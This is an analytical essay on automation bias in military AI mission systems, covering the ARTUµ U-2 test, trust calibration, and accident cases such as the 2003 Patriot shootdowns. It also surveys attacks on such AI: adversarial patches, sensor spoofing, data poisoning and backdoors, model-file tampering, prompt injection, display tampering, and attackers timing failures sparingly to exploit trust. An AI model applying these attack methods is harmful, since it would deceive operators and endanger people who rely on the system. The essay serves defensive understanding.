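# Over-reliance on AI in military mission systems, and the vulnerability of those systems to attack or tampering

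## What AI controls in a military mission system, and the two concerns

A mission system consists of the sensors, targeting, navigation and communications equipment that a military platform uses to do its job. Designers keep it separate from flight-critical functions, whose failure can cause the loss of the aircraft. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in both, which raises two concerns. Crews and commanders may rely on the AI more than its accuracy warrants, and an enemy or an insider may deceive or alter it.

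Both concerns came up at the U.S. Air Force's first flight with AI as a working crew member. On 15 December 2020, a U-2 spy plane from Beale Air Force Base in California carried one pilot, a major with the call sign "Vudu", and a program named ARTUµ (pronounced "R2") in an exercise that simulated a missile strike. According to the Air Force's official release, *AI Copilot*, the pilot flew the aircraft while ARTUµ handled the sensors and "tactical navigation". The two shared one radar, which ARTUµ used to search for enemy launchers and the pilot used to watch for hostile aircraft.

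Those two jobs competed for the radar. ARTUµ made the final calls "with no pilot override", according to Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, who is quoted in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020). The developers had left the override out on purpose, "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", an Air Force spokesman said in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020). But the pilot, Vudu, told reporters that the program's role was "very narrow" and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command."

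Beale Air Force Base's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020) reports that a small team under Major Ray Tierney took about two months to get from Roper's challenge to the flight. The team started from MuZero, an algorithm published by DeepMind that learns games such as chess and Go without prior knowledge of their rules. It plays, receives a score, and adjusts its play to raise the score. The Air Force turned radar operation into a game in which the program gained points for finding targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. The program trained on more than half a million simulated rounds. A program trained this way learns to do well in the simulator, so its performance in war depends on how closely the simulator resembles war.

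The flight is weak evidence of ARTUµ's accuracy. It lasted two and a half hours, as Breaking Defense reported, and followed a script in which ARTUµ faced a second algorithm. Roper described the second algorithm as a fairly smart system trying to thwart the AI, but Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, suspected that it was only a baseline for comparison. The official release gave no count of launchers found or missed. TWZ's reporter could not determine which radar the aircraft had used, because U-2s do not normally carry an air-search radar.

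Three days later Roper told the Defense Writers Group (2020), a forum for defence reporters, that the software worked like a breaker box. Each program ran in a sealed container, and the aircraft switched that container's access to each subsystem fully on or fully off. ARTUµ had access only to the radar and navigation. Roper argued that a failure would therefore endanger the mission but not the safety of the aircraft, and that military crews already know how to judge mission risk. His argument holds for errors that would otherwise reach the flight controls, but less well for the radar, because a U-2 may still be lost if its radar is searching for launchers while a fighter closes in.

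### Sensors, flight and advice

ARTUµ mainly steered a sensor. Other military AI flies the aircraft, and some only advises people. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that its team had automated both the sensors and the flight controls of a standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who can retake control with a switch. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *FQ-44A Fury* that two uncrewed FQ-44A jets carried out coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI control on 26 October 2026. AI that advises people is called a decision-support system. It recommends an identification or an action, which a person may accept or reject. One example, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, now has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

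How easily people notice an AI error depends on the AI's role. When AI misdirects a radar, the crew may never find out, because the radar shows them nothing from the areas it didn't scan. When AI makes a flying error, the aircraft's movement reveals it, often within seconds, so a pilot can react. Because the movement can be detected, it also makes run-time assurance possible, in which a simpler, trusted monitor takes over before the AI breaks a safety limit. Bad advice from AI does harm only if someone acts on it or fails to act because of it, so the danger depends as much on the person as on the software.

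In practice the roles overlap. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes practice intercepts in which the X-62A, a test aircraft converted from an F-16, used its infrared sensor readings to steer itself towards another jet. In that setup, false readings would produce a wrong flight path, with no person between the sensor and the controls.

### Too much trust and too little

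Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy in the current situation warrants. Suppose a program identifies launchers correctly in 95 of 100 desert images and in 60 of 100 forest images. A crew that accepts every finding without checking will do well over desert and badly over forest. Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right in the current conditions, so a crew with calibrated trust would rely on the program less over forest.

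Automation bias is the best-studied route to over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a program marks a school bus as a launcher and the analyst passes it on. In an omission error, a person misses something the program did not flag, such as a real launcher. Studies of older, non-AI automation in aviation and monitoring tasks have found both errors, and there is evidence of automation bias with AI too, for instance in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

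The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice. In older human-factors terms, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, over-reliance is "misuse" and under-use is "disuse", and false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, treats both automation bias and algorithm aversion as problems for military decision support. It says automation bias gets more attention because AI errors at present tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns, so operators have little reason to stop and check. It also notes that researchers have not tested either tendency enough on military AI.

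ARTUµ doesn't fit these definitions well, because Vudu had no override and so could neither accept nor reject what the program did with the radar. If there was over-reliance, the people who designed the test built it into the test before take-off. The same is true of any system whose output takes effect without a person's consent, so training operators to be sceptical cannot be the whole remedy.

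Roper told the reporters that trusting AI "means trusting it under conditions and risks that are understood", and that the Air Force had none of that yet. He expected pilots to develop an instinct for when their AI was performing well, as they have for stealth, and to hand over or take back control accordingly. He also welcomed the U-2 wing's decision to log ARTUµ as a pilot, reasoning that nobody assumes a pilot is infallible.

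Both ideas have problems. The Air Force certifies human pilots before it relies on them, but in December 2020 it had no such process for AI. The comparison with stealth is weaker still. A pilot's feel for stealth rests on physics that stays the same from flight to flight, and Roper himself pointed out that neural networks have no such foundation. He also wanted to update the software often, even in mid-flight, so the instincts a pilot developed with one version might be wrong for the next.

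Kahn reported a more basic objection from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Sharkey argued that operating at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless, and pointed out that the reconnaissance in the exercise had helped select targets for a missile strike. On his view, it hardly matters how well the pilot calibrates trust in the AI, because the pilot has no time to use that judgement.

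### Where an attacker can reach the system

Roper assumed that adversaries would attack military AI. In June 2020, six months before the flight, he called modern AI fragile and vulnerable in combat, according to Janes' *US Air Force seeks hardened artificial intelligence algorithms to assist aircraft piloting*. After the flight, he told the Defense Writers Group that AI was "too fragile" to be given full control when an adversary might be interfering with it, but too powerful to leave out when it was working well. He said AI pilots flying alone would be vulnerable to counter-AI techniques, because war has no fixed rules for a program to learn and an enemy can exploit the rules it has inferred. He accepted that risk for cheap drones, but in a crewed fighter he wanted AI in a supporting role, with a human to step in when someone interfered with it.

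*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For a mission system, it is easier to sort them by location, starting outside the aircraft and working inwards to the crew.

An attacker can change the scene a system observes without touching the system itself. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model miss or misname an object when placed in a scene. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a few stickers made a self-driving car's program read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Bruce Draper, who ran a DARPA programme on such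 deception, compared it to camouflage. These patterns are meant to fool a vision model rather than the human eye, so a person looking at the same scene may notice nothing wrong.

Next is the signal on its way into the sensor. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real; jamming only drowns the true one. The difference matters for trust. A jammed navigation receiver usually shows that it has lost its signal, while a spoofed one goes on displaying a position, and the position is wrong. (Reim's article uses "spoofing" for any deception of AI, stickers included. The narrower sense is the usual one in electronic warfare.)

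An attacker can compromise an AI system long before any mission by corrupting its training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. This is called data poisoning. It may degrade the model's behaviour generally, or it may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present and that ordinary testing will therefore probably miss. ARTUµ learned from a simulator, so anyone able to alter the simulator could have altered what it learned. Roper hoped for a fleet in which every aircraft's AI learns at once from what one of them discovers. In such a fleet, something false learned by one aircraft's AI would also spread to the others.

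The trained model is itself a target. It is a file of numbers, and an insider or intruder who can write to that file can change the model's behaviour or plant a backdoor without access to the training data. Someone who can only copy the file can still study the model's weaknesses for as long as they like.

Ordinary software around the model brings it data, carries out its outputs and installs updates. Roper conceded that the shared platforms on which the Air Force now writes its code had become "a single thing to attack", and that the effects of an attack would spread to many programmes. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model reads, such as an intercepted message or a report, and the model follows that text as an instruction.

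The display comes last. An attacker can change the symbol, label or confidence figure that the operator sees, even while the model is working perfectly. This attack succeeds only if the operator believes the screen, so over-reliance on the system makes the tampering more likely to work.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Those with white-box access know how it works internally and can work out which change will mislead it. If they have only black-box access, they can observe its behaviour but have to probe for inputs that make it fail. Reim reported that DARPA was already asking for black-box methods in April 2020, for cases where neither the training data nor the design of the vision system is available. An army facing an enemy's sensor for the first time is closer to this black-box position, though a captured drone or a leaked file can quickly give it more information.

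### The cost of doubt

Many officers worry just as much about using AI too little. A crew that ignores a correct missile warning can die, and a headquarters that checks every recommendation by hand may act only after the target has moved or fired first. Roper told the Defense Writers Group that he feared "fighting tomorrow's war with yesterday's AI", which he said could well happen if the Air Force grew content with what it had achieved and stopped keeping up. The official release described the stakes as "ceding decision advantage to our adversaries". Relying on people is not automatically safer, either. Draper noted that AI can pick out patterns in confusing data that humans struggle with, and a crew that always distrusts it loses its help in cases where it detects more than they can.

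Electronic warfare is a precedent for fielding equipment that an enemy can defeat. RAND, the American research institute, compares the present situation to the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept developing radio and radar, and devices to counter them. Both sides used radar anyway. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for AI that nobody can fool, but it does not show how much a commander should rely on a particular system at a particular time.

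The two camps disagree mainly over speed. If AI's advantage is that it acts faster than a person can check, requiring a human check sacrifices some of that advantage, but dropping the check removes the safeguard Roper was counting on in crewed aircraft. Hawk Carlisle, a retired general who had led Air Combat Command, told Breaking Defense that the real question was "where a person in the loop needs to be".

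The evidence for an answer is very uneven. Psychological theory explains why operators over-rely on AI and when an attacker can exploit that. Accident reports show how trust affected real emergencies, but only those that went wrong. Experiments on operators can count commission and omission errors, usually with no lives at stake, and attack experiments can count the errors of models that process camera and radar data. Flight tests show how AI controllers and their safety monitors perform in actual flight. Reports from wars and field exercises come closest to the conditions that matter, but armed forces have reasons not to disclose their failures. Audits check whether armed forces test and train as their own rules require.

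## Theory: why operators over-rely, and how an attacker gains from it

Most of the theory of over-reliance predates modern AI. Psychologists and engineers developed it to explain problems in process plants and airliner cockpits, where automatic controls did the routine work and people monitored them. It also applies to AI because it mainly concerns how people behave when they monitor a machine.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

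Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, criticised how engineers divided work between people and machines. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the rest. This usually means that operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator makes few, well-timed adjustments, but after a long spell of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An emergency leaves no time for this, and it probably also calls for unusual actions, which require more skill than normal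 from an operator who is out of practice.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

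The problem is worst where a computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person can. It may weigh more factors, more quickly, than its supervisor can follow, so the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An analyst who approves targets that a program has proposed after sorting thousands of images is in much the same position.

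A system that rarely fails gives its operator little reason to check it and little practice at checking. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. She advised against staging extra computer failures to keep people alert, since operators would stop trusting the system. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Simulators have the same limit when preparing operators for new kinds of attack.

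### How trust grows and lags

An operator who cannot follow a machine's reasoning still has to decide how far to trust it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. A pilot may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because there is too much else to do.

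According to Lee and See, trust needs resolution and specificity as well as good calibration. Resolution means that trust changes when the system's ability changes, and specificity means that it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. A crew that sees equal numbers of desert and forest images might expect the launcher-finding program to be right about 78 times in 100 on both. That figure is midway between the program's desert and forest scores, so the crew's trust is well calibrated on average but wrong for each kind of image.

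Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these but can collapse when it rests on only one. Operators can learn little about how a neural network works, so they probably rely heavily on its past performance.

Trust also reinforces itself. People use a system they trust, see it work and trust it more. They then check it less, so they may miss occasional faults and go on trusting it more. They leave a system they distrust unused, so they don't see evidence that could change their minds. Lee and See also describe experiments in which trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually after the repair, roughly along an exponential curve. An equation with this time lag explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators'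 reliance. Because of this lag, a brief attack in combat may be over before the crew's trust has adjusted.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces over-reliance to the operator, the design of the interface, and the organisation's training and rules. Either of the last two can make skilled people more likely to accept the machine's output.

### Boredom or overload

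Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain complacency in terms of attention. Complacent operators detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this happens when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a complacent operator may be working hard on other tasks.

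Lee and See describe experiments that support this. People who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks tended to miss its failures, while people whose only job was to monitor it caught almost all of them. Researchers repeated the multi-task experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer faults, and got the same results.

These results are hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's half hour, since people with nothing else to do ought to be the most bored. The two accounts may describe different workplaces, one a quiet operations room and the other a busy cockpit. Overload also doesn't explain every case. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task work as well, such as reading medical scans. Taking tasks away from a crew should therefore reduce the problem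 but not eliminate it. Another remedy has some experimental support. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, handing the monitoring task back to the operator for ten minutes improved the detection of later failures.

### Why most alarms can be false

An operator with plenty of time and attention can still misjudge a system by mistaking its accuracy for the chance that its alarm is true. That chance also depends on the base rate, or how common the thing being detected is.

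Suppose 1 radar contact in 200 is hostile, and a classifier labels 95% of hostile contacts and 95% of harmless ones correctly. Out of 20,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 harmless contacts, so only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are true. A crew that treats each alarm as 95% certain overestimates the chance that the contact is hostile about tenfold.

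Of the 18,910 contacts the classifier labels harmless, only 5 are threats, or roughly 1 in 3,800. The crew will see false alarms constantly but almost never find a missed threat by checking those contacts, so it learns to doubt the alarms and trust the harmless labels. That is sensible on average, but it means nobody finds the 5 missed threats.

The base rate changes with the situation. If 1 contact in 4 is hostile, as might happen in a major battle, about 86% of the same classifier's alarms are true. The level of trust that suited a peacetime patrol would then be far too low, even though the software is unchanged.

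An attacker can also exploit false alarms. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false ones, although in one experiment this effect disappeared when people heard a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred. An enemy who can set off enough false alarms may get a crew to ignore the true ones, without having to hide the real threat from the warning system.

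### When the more accurate system is the worse choice

For errors that get past the operator, a simple formula brings the two concerns together. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong and *q* the operator's chance of catching an error. The share of cases that end in an undetected error is then

*e*(1 − *q*).

In a hypothetical example, System A is wrong in 5% of cases, often enough to keep its operators alert, and they catch 80% of its errors. Undetected errors therefore occur in 1% of cases. System B is wrong in only 1% of cases, but its operators have grown used to it being right and catch only 30% of its errors, so undetected errors occur in 0.7% of cases. System B is therefore better in ordinary use, even though its operators are less watchful.

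Now suppose an attacker can make either system fail in half of the cases attacked, and the operators are as watchful as before.

| Share of cases ending in an undetected error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 1% | 0.7% |
| Attacked cases, operators as watchful as before | 10% | 35% |
| Attacked cases that operators cannot check | 50% | 50% |

B saves 0.3 undetected errors in every 100 ordinary cases and adds 25 in every 100 attacked ones. If *a* is the share of cases that come under attack, the two systems do equally badly when

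0.01(1 − *a*) + 0.10*a* = 0.007(1 − *a*) + 0.35*a*,

which gives *a* = 0.003/0.253, or about 1.2%. Once attacks reach about 1 case in 84, B is the worse choice.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern has support elsewhere. It appears as a general rule in slides on automation failure hosted by NASA: the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. According to the slides, making the automation more transparent can reduce the trouble without losing the benefit.

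The 1.2% figure assumes, among other things, that both systems are equally easy to attack. If B failed in only 15% of attacked cases while A still failed in half, B would remain the better choice until more than a third of all cases came under attack. A buyer cannot tell from accuracy on ordinary cases which situation applies, so someone has to test resistance to attack separately.

The formula also treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out the correct advice that suspicious operators reject. It assumes that crews behave the same way with either system, which may not be true. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of them serving US officers, warn in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023) that people take more risks with technology they believe to be safe. They cite drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front, but add that later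 research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear. If a crew flew closer to danger because it trusted B, each of B's errors would do more harm.

The most important assumption is that operators catch errors caused by an attack as often as ordinary ones. Some attacks are easier to catch, since an operator who looks at the camera image may notice a strange pattern on a vehicle. But an attacker who knows the crew's procedures can choose cases the crew cannot check, such as a contact beyond visual range that only one sensor can detect. The operator's chance of catching the error then falls to zero, and A and B both let half of the attacked cases through. A loses its advantage, and B is again slightly better because of the ordinary cases. Alert operators protect a system only if they have something to compare its output with. Against this attacker, a second sensor of a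 different type would help more than warning operators about complacency.

### What an attack does to a track record

A system's record can be used to estimate how often it will fail in future. If B has made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, we can expect about 1 error in the next 100, as long as those cases arise in the same way. An attacker breaks that condition by looking for cases on which the system fails. B can be wrong once in 100 cases when nobody is interfering and half the time when someone is, even in the same week and with the same software. A longer record of cases without interference makes the first figure more precise, but not the second.

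The operators may not notice the change either. If 1.2% of B's cases come under attack, its errors per 1,000 cases rise from 10 to about 16. The operators catch 30% of these errors, so they notice about 5 where they used to notice 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The errors they miss rise from 7 to about 11.

The attacker therefore has a reason to attack sparingly. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position* that users who see a system fail stop relying on it, so an attacker who strikes too often can no longer influence them through it. After a run of correct outputs, users relax their checks, and a serious error can then pass. In the researchers' simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and well-timed ones achieved more with less interference. Because the researchers set the rules for how simulated users trust the system, the results show that the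 strategy follows from the theory, but not that real crews would behave this way. The reason for restraint also applies only to an attacker who wants the crew to follow bad advice, since one who wants them to switch the system off gains from every visible failure.

The other two grounds for trust give little protection against tampering. After someone plants a backdoor in a model, the operator's manual still describes the purpose its designers intended. Even an operator who understood the original design perfectly would be wrong about how the altered model works.

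An attacker may be able to exploit operators' trust even in a system without a good record. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people saw AI answers with explanations written by a language model. They reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with explanations designed to persuade as in correct answers with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations imitated an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Trust in each task depended mostly on that task's explanation, and little carried over from earlier tasks, although trust did gradually fall when people repeatedly detected bad explanations.

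That is evidence that trust does not depend on track records alone, at least where the AI gives its reasons in fluent prose. The participants were not military operators and risked nothing by being wrong. A radar symbol comes with no written explanation, so the finding applies most directly to language models that summarise intelligence or recommend actions. Anyone who can alter the wording of their explanations can increase trust in a wrong answer without changing the answer or the model.

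### Whether deferring is a mistake

A serious objection to treating deference as bias is that an operator who defers to a more accurate machine will make fewer mistakes. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the operator 85%, on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right about 77% of the time. An operator who always follows it will sometimes abandon a correct judgement, but will be right more often overall. Checking also takes effort. Lee and See mention a suggestion by the psychologist Neville Moray that operators who seldom check a reliable system may be striking a good balance between that effort and the chance of failure.

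The US Navy requires F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Pilots must still monitor the launch closely, according to the flight manual. Lauren Kahn uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) to argue that putting a human in control does not automatically make a system safer.

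Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system is sometimes rational, particularly when it reliably outperforms people at something they cannot verify. They use the word "bias" only when a person with the right training could have recognised contrary evidence with reasonable effort. In weak automation bias the operator never looks at that evidence, while in strong automation bias the operator looks at it and follows the machine anyway, as Patriot missile crews reportedly did in 2003 when they fired on friendly aircraft despite signs that the system was unreliable. Under this definition, a crew deceived by an attack it had no means of checking was not biased, and the fault lies with whoever left it without those means.

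They also deny that an operator's lack of confidence makes it rational to defer to an AI. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy, without being sure, but defers to an AI that rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that the applicant is a gig worker and that the AI learned from data with too few gig workers. The AI's good general record doesn't justify deferring, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt it in this case. The example is convincing, but their broader test, which judges trust by whether the resulting decisions were correct, is less so, because a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong. They cite an experiment in which pathologists changed their estimates to match an AI's in 67 cases, and the change helped in 29 and hurt in 38. A split that close could be chance, and it doesn't settle whether deferring was a bad rule.

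A better reply to the objection is that conditions change. The machine is right in 77% of disagreements only while its overall accuracy is 95%. If an attack cuts that accuracy to 50%, it is right in only 15% of disagreements, and the operator should overrule it instead of deferring. Disagreements also rise from about 19% of cases to 50%, so a sudden run of them is a warning. But an operator who cannot tell attacked cases from ordinary ones still does better by always deferring, unless more than about 22% of cases are under attack. To justify overruling a more accurate machine, the operator therefore needs some sign that an attack is happening now, beyond knowing that one is possible. The enemy has little influence over a catapult launch, which is much the same each time, but controls much of what the sensor observes in target identification.

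Correlated errors weaken the objection further. The 77% figure depends on the person and the machine making mistakes independently, but an operator who sees only the machine's processed picture tends to share its mistakes. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes the model's attention and the operator's as two gates in series: a model told to look for one thing may leave out an unexpected hazard, and an operator who trusts it is badly placed to notice the omission. Across a whole force, analysts who work separately usually make different mistakes, but those who defer to the same model all repeat its errors, so an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against all of them.

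A system can keep the operator's judgement independent by asking for it before showing its own recommendation. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance. Participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require them to answer first. Answering first also takes time, which a crew under missile attack may not have.

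The last reply concerns accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and Lauren Kahn likewise insists that people stay responsible for what an autonomous system does. This reply doesn't show that deferring to the machine produces more errors. If the machine is the better judge, a duty to overrule it on personal conviction could lead to more deaths. But the reply does require the armed force that assigns the responsibility to give people the means to exercise it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, argues that human involvement improves accountability only when the person has the authority, evidence, time and interface to act. Otherwise the person becomes a "liability sink", blamed for decisions they could not understand or stop. An officer who has ten seconds to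 approve a target and sees only the machine's label fits that description.

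## Accidents and near misses: what reports say about trust in automation

Air-defence crews were making hurried decisions based on a machine's label long before modern AI. Two of the best-known accidents involved missile systems that followed fixed rules written by engineers. Three more recent cases involve AI that analyses intelligence or proposes targets. Outdated data, poor design and orders from superiors often did as much harm as human trust in machines, which commentators have blamed for most of these cases.

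None of the five cases is known to have involved an attack on the system. They show how people cope with a machine's accidental errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks approaching objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. Kahn and colleagues describe separate settings for identifying objects and launching missiles. In manual mode, a soldier identifies each object from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic radio challenge known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In automatic identification mode, the software does this. The launch setting can be semi-automatic, where the software ranks the threats and a soldier orders the launch, or automatic, where the software fires unless a soldier stops it.

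In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

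The British board also found faults that were not the crew's. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, when it should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

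In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", as Kahn and colleagues report, and found that the system's displays, software and operating procedures did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster and a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. But training relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement, and the Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it.

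In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a soldier to confirm the launch, and a soldier did confirm it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice a fully automatic one.

Jovchevski and colleagues call this automation bias because the operators had seen faulty displays, but that explains only part of it. The crew could know that the system made mistakes without knowing whether this label was one of them, and the missing IFF reply seemed to support the label. A better reason for doubt was that friendly aircraft over Kuwait far outnumbered Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. The British board found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The crew was therefore unlikely to consider a false alarm during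 that minute, when it believed a missile was heading for its own radar.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as the Patriot, but the Navy has organised its use very differently. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, yet the worst accident associated with either system involved Aegis.

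On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from nearby Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might. The ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

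The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Under that stress, they seem to have mistaken what they saw for the attack they expected.

Relying more on the system's data would have saved the airliner, but the accident is not a clear case of algorithm aversion. The crew appear to have misread the data, and there is little sign that they understood it and chose to reject it. People added to a decision may catch a machine's errors, but they can also make errors of their own.

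Navy training continued to stress the limits of identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. A 1991 manual warned that the equipment might malfunction and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that gave no reply. But if time was short and the correct reply did not come, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that distrusts a machine is therefore not necessarily slower to fire, because that depends on what the crew does when in doubt.

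Kahn and colleagues present the Patriot and Aegis as similar technology under opposite policies, with the Army relying more on the machine and the Navy more on the human. Their comparison shows that neither policy rules out disaster. It doesn't establish which policy is safer, because the accidents happened 15 years apart in different wars, and nobody has compared them with the number of tracks each system handled correctly.

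### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In a near miss during the 2026 war with Iran, a chatbot's error reached people through a written intelligence report rather than a radar label. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the US military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after the intelligence report falsely claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

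*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

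Armed personnel got ready to board, according to two of CNN's sources, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, according to CNN's text, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They called off the boarding. No account gives the time the military had spent preparing or the reason for the closer look.

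The story rests on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody can check that judgement about how China would have reacted.

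Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. The description fits the analyst better than it fits the officers who read the report. The analyst had intelligence to compare with the chatbot's answer and apparently did not compare it carefully enough. The officers had a document in the usual format, and nothing in CNN's account suggests they could tell from it that a chatbot had identified the cargo. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, so a warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them. Labelling the chatbot's findings in the report and linking to the original intelligence might have helped.

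Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. The second use of AI in this case had that effect, because it added no evidence about the cargo and removed the signs of haste or uncertainty that might have made a reader ask for evidence.

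The check worked because officials went back to the underlying intelligence. A second chatbot summary of the first report would probably have repeated the mistake. Unlike the Patriot crew, the officials had both the intelligence to consult and time to consult it, since a cargo ship moves slowly and boarding it takes preparation.

### The school in Minab, 2026

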